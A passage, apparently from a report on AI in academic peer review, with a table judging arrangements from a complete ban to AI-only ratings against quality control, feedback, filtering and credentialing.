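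The table compares these arrangements against the four purposes of review. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, and only the ICLR advice has been tested in a randomised trial.

| Arrangement | Quality control | Feedback | Filtering | Credentialing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | Loses errors that AI would find | Human comments only | Keeps varied human judgements | Depends on compliance |
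| AI for background and polishing | Little direct gain | Clearer wording | Little change | Human assessment remains |
| AI advice to reviewers | Fewer misreadings | More specific comments | No clear gain | Little change |
| AI review before human review | Strong for checkable faults | Early comments, possibly too many | Faster, but depends on the model | Can certify named checks |
| Criticism separate from the score | Second check on criticisms | Human and AI comments | May limit unsupported scores | Leaves a record of the checks |
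| Dossier, with humans for hard cases | Promising where AI finds errors well | Best supported use | Untested, and authors can adapt to it | Says more about the paper than its author |
| AI ratings alone | Only as good as the rating | Little, unless comments accompany the score | Very fast, but imposes one taste | Poor basis for judging careers |
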